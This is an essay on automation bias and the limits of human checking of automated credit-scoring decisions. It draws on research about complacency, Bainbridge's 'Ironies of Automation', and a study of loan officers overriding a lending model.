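Neville Moray argues that it can be rational to check a reliable machine only occasionally, because a person with several jobs who watches one machine constantly neglects the others. There must therefore be a best rate of checking, and it will be low if failures are rare or do little harm. Alberdi and colleagues also cite Moray's complaint that calling operators "complacent" blames them for what is often a fault in the machine's design.

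Suppose 0.5% of green and red lights are wrong, and an analyst who checks a file with an error has a 60% chance of catching it. Suppose also that a wrong decision costs the lender 2,000 euros on average, and a check costs 15 euros in working time.

expected saving per check = error rate × chance of catching the error × loss avoided

= 0.005 × 0.60 × 2,000 = 6 euros

Checking costs the lender 15 euros and saves it 6, so the lender is better off not checking. Checking would save money only if more than 1.25% of the lights were wrong, which may be true for some groups of applicants but not others. An analyst who opens few files under these conditions could be acting in her employer's interests.

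The applicant has interests too. If a wrong decision costs her another 4,000 euros, perhaps because she has to borrow elsewhere at a much higher rate, the loss avoided is 6,000 euros:

0.005 × 0.60 × 6,000 = 18 euros

Now the check is worth more than it costs, but the lender pays the 15 euros and most of the benefit goes to someone else. This is a reason for a regulator to require checks that a lender would not choose to make, though it doesn't show that the analyst is biased.

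The calculation also assumes that checking never does harm. If the analyst reverses two sound decisions in every thousand, at the same cost of 6,000 euros each, the loss is about 12 euros per file. The net saving falls from 18 euros to about 6, and the check is again not worthwhile. The value of a human check therefore depends as much on how often the reviewer reverses sound decisions as on how many bad ones she catches.

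*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a laboratory flight simulation with one automated task. In this model, the best pattern of checking is the same however reliable the automation is. When the model was applied to data from an earlier experiment, people using constant, highly reliable automation had a higher penalty than the best pattern would give. That is evidence of inefficiency, which can come from checking too often as well as too rarely.

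### Counting what people checked

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin responded to Moray by proposing a different benchmark. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When something broke, such as a valve in the oxygen supply, an automated aid identified the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis before acting on it by opening displays of tank levels, flow rates and other readings.

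For each fault, the researchers knew exactly which readings a person needed to confirm or reject the diagnosis, so they could calculate the share that each participant had opened. They measured complacency as the shortfall from complete verification while the aid was still working correctly. Because they did not infer complacency from a later accident, their measure is not open to Dekker and Hollnagel's charge that the concept is circular.

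Participants checked too little by this standard. Late in the experiment, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Most participants noticed, and those who followed it had generally checked less than the others. Participants who had experienced failures of the aid during training checked more than those who had only been told that failures could happen, but they still did not check everything.

This doesn't fully answer Moray's objection. Certainty requires complete verification, which may not be worth the time when the aid is nearly always right. An employer who had timed the checks might have accepted less checking. But the experiment does link incomplete checking with acting on bad advice, which matters to the nurse whether or not the checking policy made economic sense. A bank could use the same method. If a recorded default caused a red light, the officer might have to verify the name, date of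 birth and address on the bureau record, and software could log whether the officer opened each one.

### Seeing the evidence and following the advice anyway

Such a log would still miss some failures. In later experiments with the spacecraft, a few people opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, yet carried out the wrong repair. They did not weigh the contrary evidence properly, although Skitka's study with an imagined aircraft had suggested that people do so once they have it.

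In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) distinguish three ways people end up following a wrong diagnosis. Some don't collect all the evidence. Others collect it but discount it, for example by deciding that a sensor must be faulty because the aid is so rarely wrong. Others look at the evidence without taking it in, as people did when the gauges lay directly over their tracking task.

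The way to prevent the error depends on its cause. More time helps an officer who skipped the payslip because she was in a hurry. It may do little for one who read the payslip but trusted the software more. She would need a reason to take her own evidence seriously, such as knowing how often credit bureaus mix up two people's records. A rule that officers must open the payslip doesn't help one who opened it without taking in what it said.

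It can also be right to discount evidence that contradicts an automated aid. If a sensor fails more often than the aid does, the sensor is more likely to be wrong when the two disagree. The spacecraft participants were wrong to discount the readings because those readings were conclusive. Evidence in lending seldom is. A mismatched date of birth is close to proof, but an officer may be right to let the score outweigh an adviser's impression that the nurse seems dependable.

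### One model for both problems

Researchers first studied complacency among people who monitor machines and automation bias among people who take advice from them. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap, because attention is central to both. Their integrated model begins with a person's readiness to rely on a particular system, which depends on her attitudes, how reliable and consistent the system is, and how much of the job it does. This readiness can lead to errors only when circumstances, such as a heavy workload or tiredness, encourage her to neglect or barely process other information.

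The machine is usually right, so relying on it rarely causes trouble, and this makes the reviewer more willing to rely on it next time. If the machine fails while the reviewer isn't paying attention, the result may be an omission error if it gave no warning, or a commission error if it gave wrong advice. Noticing a failure makes the reviewer check more.

An officer in her first month with new software might read every document behind a red light and find that the light was right 50 times in a row. By the third month, she reads them only on quiet days. The bureau's confusion about the nurse comes up on a busy Friday, and she refuses the loan without reading the documents. The nurse borrows elsewhere and never complains, so the officer takes this for the 51st correct light and becomes even less likely to check the next one.

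The model explains why the effect appears in experts and teams as well as in novices working alone, since neither experience nor working with others removes the competition for attention. It also explains why experiencing failures in training helps. But it includes so many influences, without specifying how strong each one is, that almost any result would fit it. Researchers can test its individual links more easily than the whole. The active discounting that Manzey's group later described is also hard to explain by attention alone, because a person has to attend to evidence to discount it.

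### Advice from newer AI

In the classic experiments, participants used warning systems and simple diagnostic aids that they knew followed fixed rules. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that researchers have since documented automation bias in medicine, hiring and national security, among other fields. Large language models also give reasons for their advice. Good reasons might help a reviewer spot a mistake, but bad reasons that seem plausible might lead her to miss it.

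Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how wrong advice affects diagnosis among 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed training in the use of AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger ones. Half of the doctors received sound recommendations for all six cases, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three. Average diagnostic accuracy was 85% in the first group and 73% in the second.

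The doctors clearly resisted some of the errors, or the second group would have done far worse. But they knew they were in a study and had only six cases to consider. An officer on her two-hundredth file has less reason to be suspicious. Better models may make errors harder to catch in one respect. If a model's advice is wrong in one case out of 200, and the explanation is as fluent as in the other 199, the reviewer gets very little practice at recognising an error.

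*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments with participants in the Netherlands, including civil servants in one of them. Participants made a decision after seeing a prediction, which some were told came from an algorithm and others from a human expert. Those who were told it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it. People may therefore defer to any confident recommendation, in which case replacing the model with a senior colleague would not solve the problem.

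### People who reject good advice

Some people have the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, which is a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their experiments, participants could stake a bonus on forecasts by a statistical model or by a person, often themselves. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecasts. They seemed to forgive mistakes in a person that they would not forgive in a model.

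Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that lay people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. National security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

The findings differ partly because of whether people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Participants in *Algorithm Appreciation* generally had not, whereas those in the aversion experiments had. In the spacecraft experiments, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch likewise found that a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of successes did. Knowledge of the technology may also matter. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, while those who knew a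 little relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

The mistakes that bank staff happen to see could lead them to trust the software too much or too little. If it wrongly refuses a well-known local doctor, colleagues will remember and talk about it for months, but a wrong approval surfaces a year later in another department. Staff may therefore come to distrust the software's refusals, including the sound ones, while still accepting its approvals without much thought.

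A lender can't tell these tendencies apart by counting overrides. Suppose the model is right about 90 out of 100 applications, and two loan officers each override ten of its recommendations, a rate of 10%. The first officer overrides the ten that were wrong and gets all 100 right, while the second overrides ten that were right, accepts the ten that were wrong, and gets only 80 right.

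## Can a credit analyst check a big-data score as it is produced?

The two officers who each overrode ten recommendations differed only in whether the recommendations they overrode were wrong. To override the wrong ones, an officer has to recognise a bad score while it is on her screen, long before anyone knows whether the applicant will repay. An old argument about industrial automation implies that she can't, even if she has no other work and doesn't trust the software too much.

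### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate. Bainbridge called these leftovers "an arbitrary collection of tasks". They usually include watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

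Meanwhile the operators lose the manual skills they would need to take over, because they no longer practice them. Their knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, since people recall best what they use often and gain this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. After years of watching a plant run itself, an experienced operator may be a beginner again when it breaks down and the job demands more skill than usual.

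Bainbridge then argued that an operator who monitors a computer's decisions has "an impossible task". If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person, weigh more factors and apply more exact criteria. The operator therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no good standard for judging them.

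That conclusion depends on the condition introduced by "if". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, quotes the passage in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) but leaves out the sentence with the condition, which makes the task seem impossible in every case. Lenders often automate for other reasons, such as saving time. *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) argues for automation by assuming that a person needs five minutes per decision, so a thousand applications would take about 83 hours, while a model needs milliseconds for each. The models it describes learn to imitate human decisions, partly from inspectors' feedback. A lender that uses such a model to save time has not shown that its staff judge badly.

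Bainbridge also wrote that for a person to be able to check a computer's decisions, the computer would have to use methods the person can follow, at a speed the person can keep up with, even if that is less efficient. A scorecard with twelve criteria comes close to meeting this requirement, but a big-data scoring model does not.

### Four difficulties for the person watching

Later writers on machine learning call this the control problem and identify four difficulties within it, which concern the reviewer's capacity, attention, attitude and "currency" (whether her skills are up to date).

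Credit reference agencies supply up to 400 variables for a score, according to Gsenger and Strle. At one variable a second, an analyst would need 6 minutes and 40 seconds to read all 400, longer than the five minutes assumed above. One Chinese lender's model uses about 20,000 variables, which would take her 5.6 hours. In five minutes she would read 300 of them, or 1.5%.

Reading the list of variables would not tell the analyst how they combine in the score. There are 79,800 pairs among 400 variables and about 200 million among 20,000. Most won't matter, but she can't tell from the list which ones do.

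This calculation shows that an analyst can't read everything, but experts rarely do. One credit risk manager told Züger and colleagues that someone with ten years' experience knows very quickly where to look. That experience helps when the problem is somewhere the analyst has learned to expect it, such as in a payslip, but it helps less when the score depends on hundreds of small signals, none of which looks unusual.

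Bainbridge drew too strong a general rule from vigilance studies when she argued that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. The students at the simulated radar screen worked for two hours and slowed down, but they still caught most of the problems.

The attitude problem is that people come to rely too much on a system that usually works. In the gauge experiments, people with consistently less reliable software did not monitor it significantly better. This gives reason to doubt some writers' inference that a plainly unreliable system avoids the problem because nobody trusts it enough to stop watching.

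These difficulties can make each other worse. An analyst who can't follow how a score was produced has more reason to defer to it, and deferring more often gives her less practice at judging for herself.

### How much of this is known about credit?

Gsenger and Strle apply the psychology of automation to credit scoring, but note that there is little research on attitudes to automated systems in this field. Their main evidence is a study by Schäufele of people who operated credit scoring systems. These operators could file a complaint about a decision, but often saw no reason to question it. Gsenger and Strle take this as a sign of automation bias, because the operators seemed to hand responsibility to the system and avoid a complex calculation.

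The inference is plausible but incomplete. An operator who never objects may be neglecting evidence or may have seen none worth raising. A researcher could tell these apart only with cases where the score was wrong and the operator could have found out. Gsenger and Strle also suggest that commission errors occur when a possibly biased profile leads to bad credit terms. That would show a fault in the model. But an operator commits a commission error only by acting on wrong advice, and harsh terms are not always wrong.

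They also describe an experiment by Alexander and colleagues in which people solved mazes for five dollars each and could pay two dollars for an algorithm's help. People were more likely to adopt the algorithm when told that most others used it than when told it was 75% accurate. Those who adopted it were less attentive and performed worst. Solving mazes is very different from assessing loans, but lenders may face a similar pressure. A loan officer may trust a bureau score because every other bank uses it, though that is little evidence that the score suits the applicant in front of her.

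The analyst's trust would need what Gsenger and Strle call good resolution, meaning that it rises and falls with the system's actual capability. For example, she might rely heavily on the score of a salaried employee with a ten-year record and much less on the score of someone who arrived in the country last year. If she trusts both scores equally, she may be right on average and still wrong about most of the newcomers whose scores are misleading.

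### Judgement that nobody practises

The traffic-light system also changes what an analyst learns. Suppose that before automation, she and her colleagues decided 1,000 applications a month, most of them straightforward. Now they see only the 150 yellow ones. A trainee who joins the team reads doubtful files and rarely sees an ordinary sound borrower's file for comparison. Bainbridge reported a similar worry about the plants of her time. The people monitoring them had once been manual operators and still relied on what they had learned then, but their successors would not have that experience.

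A lender can also lose skill more directly, through hiring. Gsenger and Strle write that once computers evaluated applicants, lenders could reduce their wage bill by hiring unskilled workers in place of skilled bankers. The organisation then has fewer people who could decide without the software, even though no individual has forgotten anything.

*Managers versus Machines* (2022) examines bank managers who could change the preliminary rating that a scorecard gave a borrower. Their final ratings differed substantially from the scorecard's, but their use of discretion seems to have declined over a decade. The scorecards may have improved, or managers may have relied on them more. The study doesn't compare how well managers judged borrowers unaided at the beginning and end of the period, so it doesn't test whether they lost skill.

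The same study found that fairly simple machine-learning programs could predict the managers' choices with more than 95% accuracy. Much of their judgement therefore followed regular patterns. If a bank automates those patterns too, its managers will practise still less and will be left with the cases that fit no pattern.

Strauch (2017), in a tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, argues that the problems Bainbridge identified remain unresolved in aviation and other industries. He recalls an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people noticed failures more readily when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one. Involvement mattered as well as skill, because people at the controls could feel the system respond. An analyst who sees only the finished score lacks the comparable involvement that comes from interviewing the applicant and working out what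 she can afford.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. She added that, ironically, the most successful automation may need the largest investment in training, because it gives operators so little practice. A lender that automates to save on staff is unlikely to want to spend more on training them.

### The argument applied to lending

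The case against a real-time check of big-data scores combines these ideas with claims about credit:

1. As Bainbridge argued, no one can verify in real time that a computer is correctly applying rules that involve more factors and faster calculation than a person can manage.
2. A big-data scoring model is such a system. Sadok, Al Sakka and El Maknouzi (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and bank credit analysis*, explain that with some methods it is difficult or impossible to know which variables the predictions rest on.
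3. Applied to lending, this means that an analyst cannot verify how a big-data score came about before the decision takes effect.
4. As Bainbridge also argued, she can then only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and for that she needs an adequate standard of her own.
5. The lender uses the model because it predicts default better than its analysts do. This is a claim about lending, and it is true of some lenders but not of all.
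6. Her own standard is therefore worse than the one she is supposed to check. This applies Bainbridge's conclusion to lending.
7. Limited attention, deference and loss of practice weaken her judgement further. This comes from research on the control problem, and Gsenger and Strle extend part of it to credit.
8. An analyst therefore cannot check a big-data score in real time.

EDPS comes closest to publishing the whole argument, though it doesn't connect all eight steps. It repeats Bainbridge's conclusion and names credit approval as an example of automated decision-making, but it discusses automated decisions in general. Gsenger and Strle concentrate on trust and bias, and Sadok and colleagues treat the models' opacity mainly as an ethical and regulatory problem.

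The argument seems stronger than it is because "check" can mean several things. In an image-recognition example from the EDPS, it takes less time to confirm that a picture shows a person driving than to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. In lending, an analyst might check that the information about the applicant is true, that the model ran as its designers specified, that the estimated risk is sound, or that the decision is acceptable. She can do some of these checks much better than others.

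### Are the inputs true?

An analyst can check many facts without understanding the model. She can compare the nurse's date of birth with the bureau record, telephone the nurse's employer or ask for another payslip. The eight-step argument doesn't apply to these checks, because they don't require the analyst to predict anything better than the model does.

The number of variables limits how far she can go. Suppose each entry has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others:

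chance of at least one error = 1 − 0.999^(number of variables)

If each entry independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a file with 12 variables has about a 1.2% chance of containing an error, and a file with 400 has a 33% chance. A file with 20,000 would contain 20 errors on average. Most of them would barely change the score, so an analyst could spend an hour correcting a file without changing the decision. To work efficiently, she would need to know which entries mattered most for that applicant, which explanations of scores are meant to identify.

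The analyst has nothing to compare some entries with. Sadok and colleagues list the kinds of data that online lenders use, including browsing behaviour, contacts on social networks, typing errors and the number of times a customer has moved. The analyst could ask the nurse how often she has moved, but couldn't establish how many typing errors the nurse made on her phone last night, or whether the nurse was the one typing.

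Model builders may also have examined the data less closely than their predecessors did. Sadok and colleagues describe how a statistician traditionally looked for missing or aberrant values, grouped categories and removed redundant variables before building a scorecard. Machine-learning methods need less of this preparation, which Sadok and colleagues consider a productivity gain. But the preparation also gave the statistician a chance to notice that a variable made no sense.

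### Did the model run as specified?

Bainbridge's argument applies most directly to big-data scores. Anyone can add up the nurse's points on a scorecard and confirm that they total 600. Adding up the outputs of 500 decision trees by hand would take an analyst far longer than the applicant is likely to wait, and the analyst would probably make more mistakes than the computer.

An unaided person can't check the score in real time, but a second computer can run the same model on the same data and compare the results in a fraction of a second. Someone still has to make sure that the second computer is working, just as Bainbridge asked who would notice a failed alarm. The comparison also won't reveal a fault in the program if both computers are running it, because their results will match.

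Repeating the calculation later can be harder. In an experiment with credit data reported in Han's *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026), a routine update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the cut-off. An auditor with only the updated model could not reproduce the original refusal, and the updated model's explanation did not account for it.

A bank that stores every version of its own model can avoid this. Han is mainly concerned with agents built on language models from outside companies, which may change the models while the bank's own settings stay the same. Fixing the version of the supplier's model isn't enough, because that doesn't preserve everything else that influenced the decision, such as the information the agent retrieved that day. If an applicant complains six months later, the bank may have a record of the refusal but no way to find out how it came about.

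A score that anyone can reproduce may still be useless. A program that refuses everyone, for example, gives the same result every time. In one of Han's studies, using real credit applications, a system gave perfectly reproducible results although it could no longer tell applicants apart.

### Is the estimate sound?

An analyst can spot a wrong date of birth, but has no correct figure to compare with an estimated default risk of 5%. If the estimate is sound, about one in twenty such borrowers will default, but whether any one borrower defaults does not show whether 5% was the right figure.

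A default is still weak evidence against the estimate. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 2% chance that the model has badly misjudged borrowers like the nurse, so that their true risk is 20%. Otherwise she accepts the 5%. If the nurse defaults, the chance that the model misjudged her group becomes:

(0.02 × 0.20) / (0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 7.5%

If the nurse defaults, the analyst should be more suspicious of the estimate, but it is still far more likely that the estimate was sound and the nurse was the one borrower in twenty expected to default. If the nurse repays, the chance of a misjudgement falls only from 2% to 1.7%. The evidence becomes useful when statistical tests combine the results of many loans.

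This obstacle is different from the one Bainbridge described, which was the speed and complexity of the computer's decisions. An analyst could spend a month on the nurse's file, understand every tree in the model and still be unable to tell from this one case whether the risk was 5% or 7%. The same is true of a simple scorecard. So it is true that the analyst can't check the estimate, but the size of the model is not the main reason.

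The analyst may still have reason to doubt an estimate. If the nurse has just moved to Germany and the bank built its model on people with long German records, the estimate may not mean much for her. The analyst can notice this without having a better estimate of her own. She would then have reason to ask for more evidence, but not to assume that the true risk is higher.

### Outcomes that come late or never

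In principle, analysts could learn from experience which estimates to distrust, but they would need to see how their decisions turned out. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, but an analyst who reads 40 files a day will have read about 8,800 more by the time a borrower defaults a year later. She is unlikely to remember what she thought of that borrower's file.

Early results can also mislead a credit analyst. Suppose 100 people take out three-year loans, each with an estimated 5% risk of default, and five of them default as predicted, one in the first six months and the other four later. After six months, the default rate is 1%. An analyst who looked only at that figure might conclude that the model was far too cautious, although every estimate was sound.

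*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) describes the same difficulties in fraud detection, where the timing of feedback changes how well a model appears to perform and past decisions affect which outcomes anyone observes. Lenders can shorten the delay somewhat. According to Gsenger and Strle, lenders now re-evaluate customers continuously after granting credit, partly by watching whether they pay on time. A missed instalment in the second month is an early warning, but lenders can get it only for people who received a loan.

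An officer's own record is incomplete in the same way. If she approves 20 applicants against a red light and four default, all four appear in the bank's books, and her colleagues can criticise her for them. If she refuses 20 applicants who had a green light and a 5% risk of default, on average 19 would have repaid, but they never appear in the books, so no one can show her which good customers she turned away.

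Officers who don't see how the applicants they refuse would have repaid could learn to be too harsh. The German bank staff who refused firms in one line of business after a single default will not see such firms repay, so nothing in their experience will correct them. Data on applicants who went on to borrow elsewhere, such as Upstart collected, can supply some of the missing outcomes. But another lender may have charged a different rate or lent a different amount, so the data don't show exactly what would have happened at the first lender.

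### Is the decision acceptable?

A sound estimate of risk is not enough to decide whether to lend. The French data protection authority's *Human supervision and decision support systems* (CNIL, 2024) argues that some decisions also involve ethical concerns, social context and long-term consequences. Its example is the justice system, but the point applies to loans as well.

Suppose the nurse has 310 euros a month left after rent, food and other regular costs. If she borrows 12,000 euros over four years at 7% interest, she will pay about 287 euros a month and have 23 left. The model's prediction that she will repay may be right, because many people in her position give up almost everything else before they miss an instalment. An analyst can still see that the loan leaves her too little to replace a broken washing machine, and can suggest a cheaper car or a longer term. To do this, the analyst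 needs a few figures and some knowledge of household budgets, however many variables the model used.

The argument's fourth and sixth steps are weakest here, because they rest on the assumption that an analyst must judge a decision by the model's own standard, the prediction of default. If she judges by another standard, such as whether the applicant can live on what is left after repayments, the model's better predictions don't make her judgement worthless.

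However, some questions of acceptability are impossible to raise from a single file. Sadok and colleagues point out that divorce is one of the strongest predictors of mortgage default, so anything that predicts divorce will also help predict default. They ask whether customers would accept a bank scoring them on data from extramarital dating sites in return for better terms. An analyst who sees only the score cannot know that such data influenced it. The bank has to settle that question for all its applicants beforehand, when it chooses the data.

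### A loan can wait

Bainbridge's operators might have seconds or minutes to prevent an accident. The nurse would like her car this week, but the bank can take another day without causing an accident. Bainbridge observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. She also noted that some plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A lender could give an analyst similar time to study a file before deciding.

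The EDPS says real-time oversight may matter most because a person can still intervene before a decision takes effect, and it asks organisations to give reviewers enough time. A lender can make this review period as long as it chooses by delaying the pay-out.

However, an analyst who spends half an hour on each of 150 yellow files needs 75 hours. Reviewing all 1,000 applications would take 500 hours, or more than three months of full-time work for one person. Customers may also go elsewhere if decisions are slow, so a lender that competes on speed has a reason to keep reviews short. Sadok and colleagues cite research by Fuster and colleagues on American mortgages, which found that technology-based lenders processed applications about 20% faster than others without a noticeable decline in the quality of the loans they selected.

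A slower review can defeat the purpose of automation. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. An analyst who reassesses every application from the beginning may likewise perform worse with the score than without it.

The extra time is most useful for confirming facts and considering the applicant's circumstances. It gives the analyst little help in judging whether the estimated risk should have been 5% or 7%.

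### Facts the model never had

Analysts can also add information. The adviser who dealt with the man on severance pay had a fact that the software lacked, so she did not need to be better than the software at weighing data. Even if a model predicts better than an analyst from the same information, the analyst may improve on the model's prediction when she knows something more.

The software in that case followed fixed rules. A big-data scoring model might have picked up some of the same information from the man's bank account, which would show the severance payment and a large balance. With such a model, the analyst has something new to add less often, and it is harder for her to know when she does.

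Suppose the nurse's salary has arrived on the same day every month for six years, and the analyst concludes from this that the true risk must be below the estimated 5%. If the model already accounts for this regularity, she is counting it twice. With a twelve-item scorecard, she could check the list for it. With 400 variables, she might find none labelled "regular salary", even though several of them together carry the same information.

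There is some evidence that lenders can add useful information to a machine's assessment. Costello, Down and Mehta gave a randomly chosen half of a group of lenders a slider for adjusting a machine-generated credit model, and their adjustments helped predict how their portfolios later performed. But the lenders with the slider did no better than the others at predicting the risk of borrowers traditionally classed as opaque, for whom one might expect private knowledge to matter most.

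### When the model is much better than the analyst

Some writers on the control problem accept that people will defer to reliable systems, but argue that this does little harm once a system makes considerably fewer mistakes than a proficient expert. On this view, a lender should worry more about whether its analysts check the scores if its model is merely good than if it is excellent.

An analyst who is less accurate than a model overall can still correct some of its mistakes. Suppose the model makes 10 wrong decisions in 1,000 and an analyst working alone would make 50. She would do harm by replacing all the model's decisions with her own. But if five of the model's ten mistakes come from confusing two people with the same name, she can correct those five by comparing dates of birth. Average error rates don't show whether she can help, because they combine different kinds of mistakes.

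The bank could have software compare dates of birth and do any other check that someone can describe exactly. Once the bank has automated all of these checks, the analyst still has to find the remaining five mistakes, which no one knew how to specify in advance, among 1,000 files. Like Bainbridge's operator, she is left with the hardest part of the job and little practice at it.

The same writers therefore propose giving people part of the decision to make instead of a machine to watch. In lending, the analyst might establish what the applicant earns and whether she can live on what is left after the instalments, while the model estimates the risk of default. The analyst would practise this work on every file. A better model would not make the analyst's part redundant, because a more accurate estimate of whether the applicant will repay does not show how she will manage in the meantime.

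## Do loan officers improve on the model's recommendation?

Giving loan officers part of the decision doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions than the model would make alone. Officers may also catch few of the model's mistakes even if they improve decisions on average. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 applications wrong. At one lender, officers correct 40 of these mistakes but overturn 45 correct decisions. They catch 80% of the model's mistakes, yet the lender ends up with five more mistakes than the model would have made alone. At another lender, officers correct five mistakes and overturn no correct decisions. That lender ends up with five fewer mistakes, although its officers missed 90% of the model's mistakes.

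### A lender that brought its loan officers back

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a lender to small-business owners in Zhejiang, China. Loan officers made its lending decisions until 2020, and a model made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Because regulators had capped interest rates, the company could not charge enough to offset a high risk, and the model refused so many applications that the company's growth suffered. The company then hired new loan officers and gave them the final decision.

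A customer officer, an employee who brings in business, helps the owner apply. The model with about 20,000 variables uses sources such as the central bank's credit register and records of the applicant's spending. It recommends approval or refusal and, in either case, proposes an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer reads the model's report, talks to the applicant and the customer officer online for about 30 minutes, and decides.

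The researchers analysed 18,490 loans that the company approved in 2024. On average, officers were more generous than the model on every term. They approved credit limits of about 162,000 yuan where the model proposed 127,000, charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and allowed 25 months instead of 17.

For each loan, the researchers compared the actual profit with an estimate of what the company would have earned on the model's terms. They expressed the difference as a percentage of the amount borrowed. The mean was −0.495%, which is about 495 yuan less profit than on the model's terms for a loan of 100,000 yuan. The median was 0.02%, and officers did better than the model on 52% of the loans.

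A minority of very bad results pulled the mean below the median. Even after the researchers limited the influence of extreme values, the worst result was −27.4% and the best was 11.2%. One would expect this when officers raise credit limits, because the company earns some extra interest if the borrower repays but can lose much of the extra money it lent if she defaults.

### Estimating what the model would have earned

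The company never made the loans that the model proposed, so the researchers had to estimate the profit those loans would have earned. In their example, the model proposed a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000, and the company earned 5,933 yuan. Since the model's limit was half the officer's, the researchers assumed that the borrower would have drawn half as much under the model. The company would then have earned 3,491 yuan, so they attributed the other 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the loan, to the officer.

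But under the model's limit, this borrower could have drawn the full 100,000 yuan. If she had, at the model's higher rate, the company would have earned twice 3,491, or 6,982 yuan. The officer's decision would then have cost the company 1,049 yuan, and the officer's contribution would be −1.05% instead of 2.44%.

A different assumption about the applications the model had refused changed the sign of the officers' average contribution. For these applications, the 2025 paper used the interest rate the model proposed alongside its refusal. In a revised version, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) assumed that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate. With the same loans and officers, the officers' mean contribution rose to +0.209%, and they did better than the model on 57% of loans. The researchers conclude that officers create value on average.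 A safer conclusion is that the officers' average effect was small and that its direction depends on the return assumed when the model refuses a loan.

Liu (2026), discussing *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, objects most strongly to the assumption that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would also have defaulted on the model's. Suppose the model recommends a loan of 100,000 yuan, but the officer lends 200,000. The borrower defaults, and the company loses 60,000. The method assumes that she would also have defaulted on the smaller loan, at a loss of 30,000, so it counts only the other 30,000 against the officer. If she would have repaid the smaller loan and earned the company 8,000, the officer's decision cost 68,000. The method can also be unfair to officers, because the lower rate or longer term they offered might have prevented a default that the model's terms would have caused.

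### Soft information, personal ties and fatigue

Even if the average is uncertain, the data may show when officers do better or worse. Chen and colleagues argue that errors in the hypothetical profit are unlikely to be related to the circumstances they compared. They treated officers' written comments as evidence of soft information, and used company records to identify personal ties, pressure to meet targets, complicated applications and tiredness.

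The table shows how much higher or lower the officers' contribution was in each circumstance, in percentage points of the amount borrowed. Figures in brackets were not statistically significant at the 10% level.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | 26.9% | +0.52 | +0.40 | +0.65 |
| Comment mentions suppliers or customers | 2.4% | +0.51 | (+0.65) | (+0.35) |
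| Comment mentions family support | 7.7% | +0.86 | +0.41 | +1.34 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit | 8.3% | +0.60 | +0.42 | +0.84 |
| Client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 | +0.32 | (+0.08) |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | 5.0% | −1.05 | −1.58 | (−0.40) |
| Interest rate no higher than the customer officer suggested | 17.3% | −0.93 | −1.58 | −0.59 |
| Officer behind on approvals that day | 55.1% | −0.70 | −0.55 | −1.01 |
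| Last working hour on Friday | 2.9% | −0.63 | −0.91 | (−0.23) |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1.39 | −1.01 | −2.03 |
| Officer has little experience of the industry | 21.6% | −0.68 | −0.43 | −1.34 |
| Busiest hours of the day | 25.6% | −0.24 | (about 0) | −0.65 |
| Half-hour before dinner | 8.0% | −0.37 | (−0.27) | −0.53 |

The comments show what officers can learn in half an hour. One officer noted that a borrower was the plaintiff in a pending lawsuit. Another wrote that the son of a man who ran a food business was willing to help pay the interest.

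Chen and colleagues also treat a low interest rate as a sign that the loan officer and the customer officer are close. But a low rate reduces profit whatever the reason for it, so this measure provides only weak evidence of favouritism. Their measure of pressure is more direct. The company displayed officers' progress on a large screen in their meeting room, and officers who were behind the previous week's average pace made less profitable changes to the model's terms.

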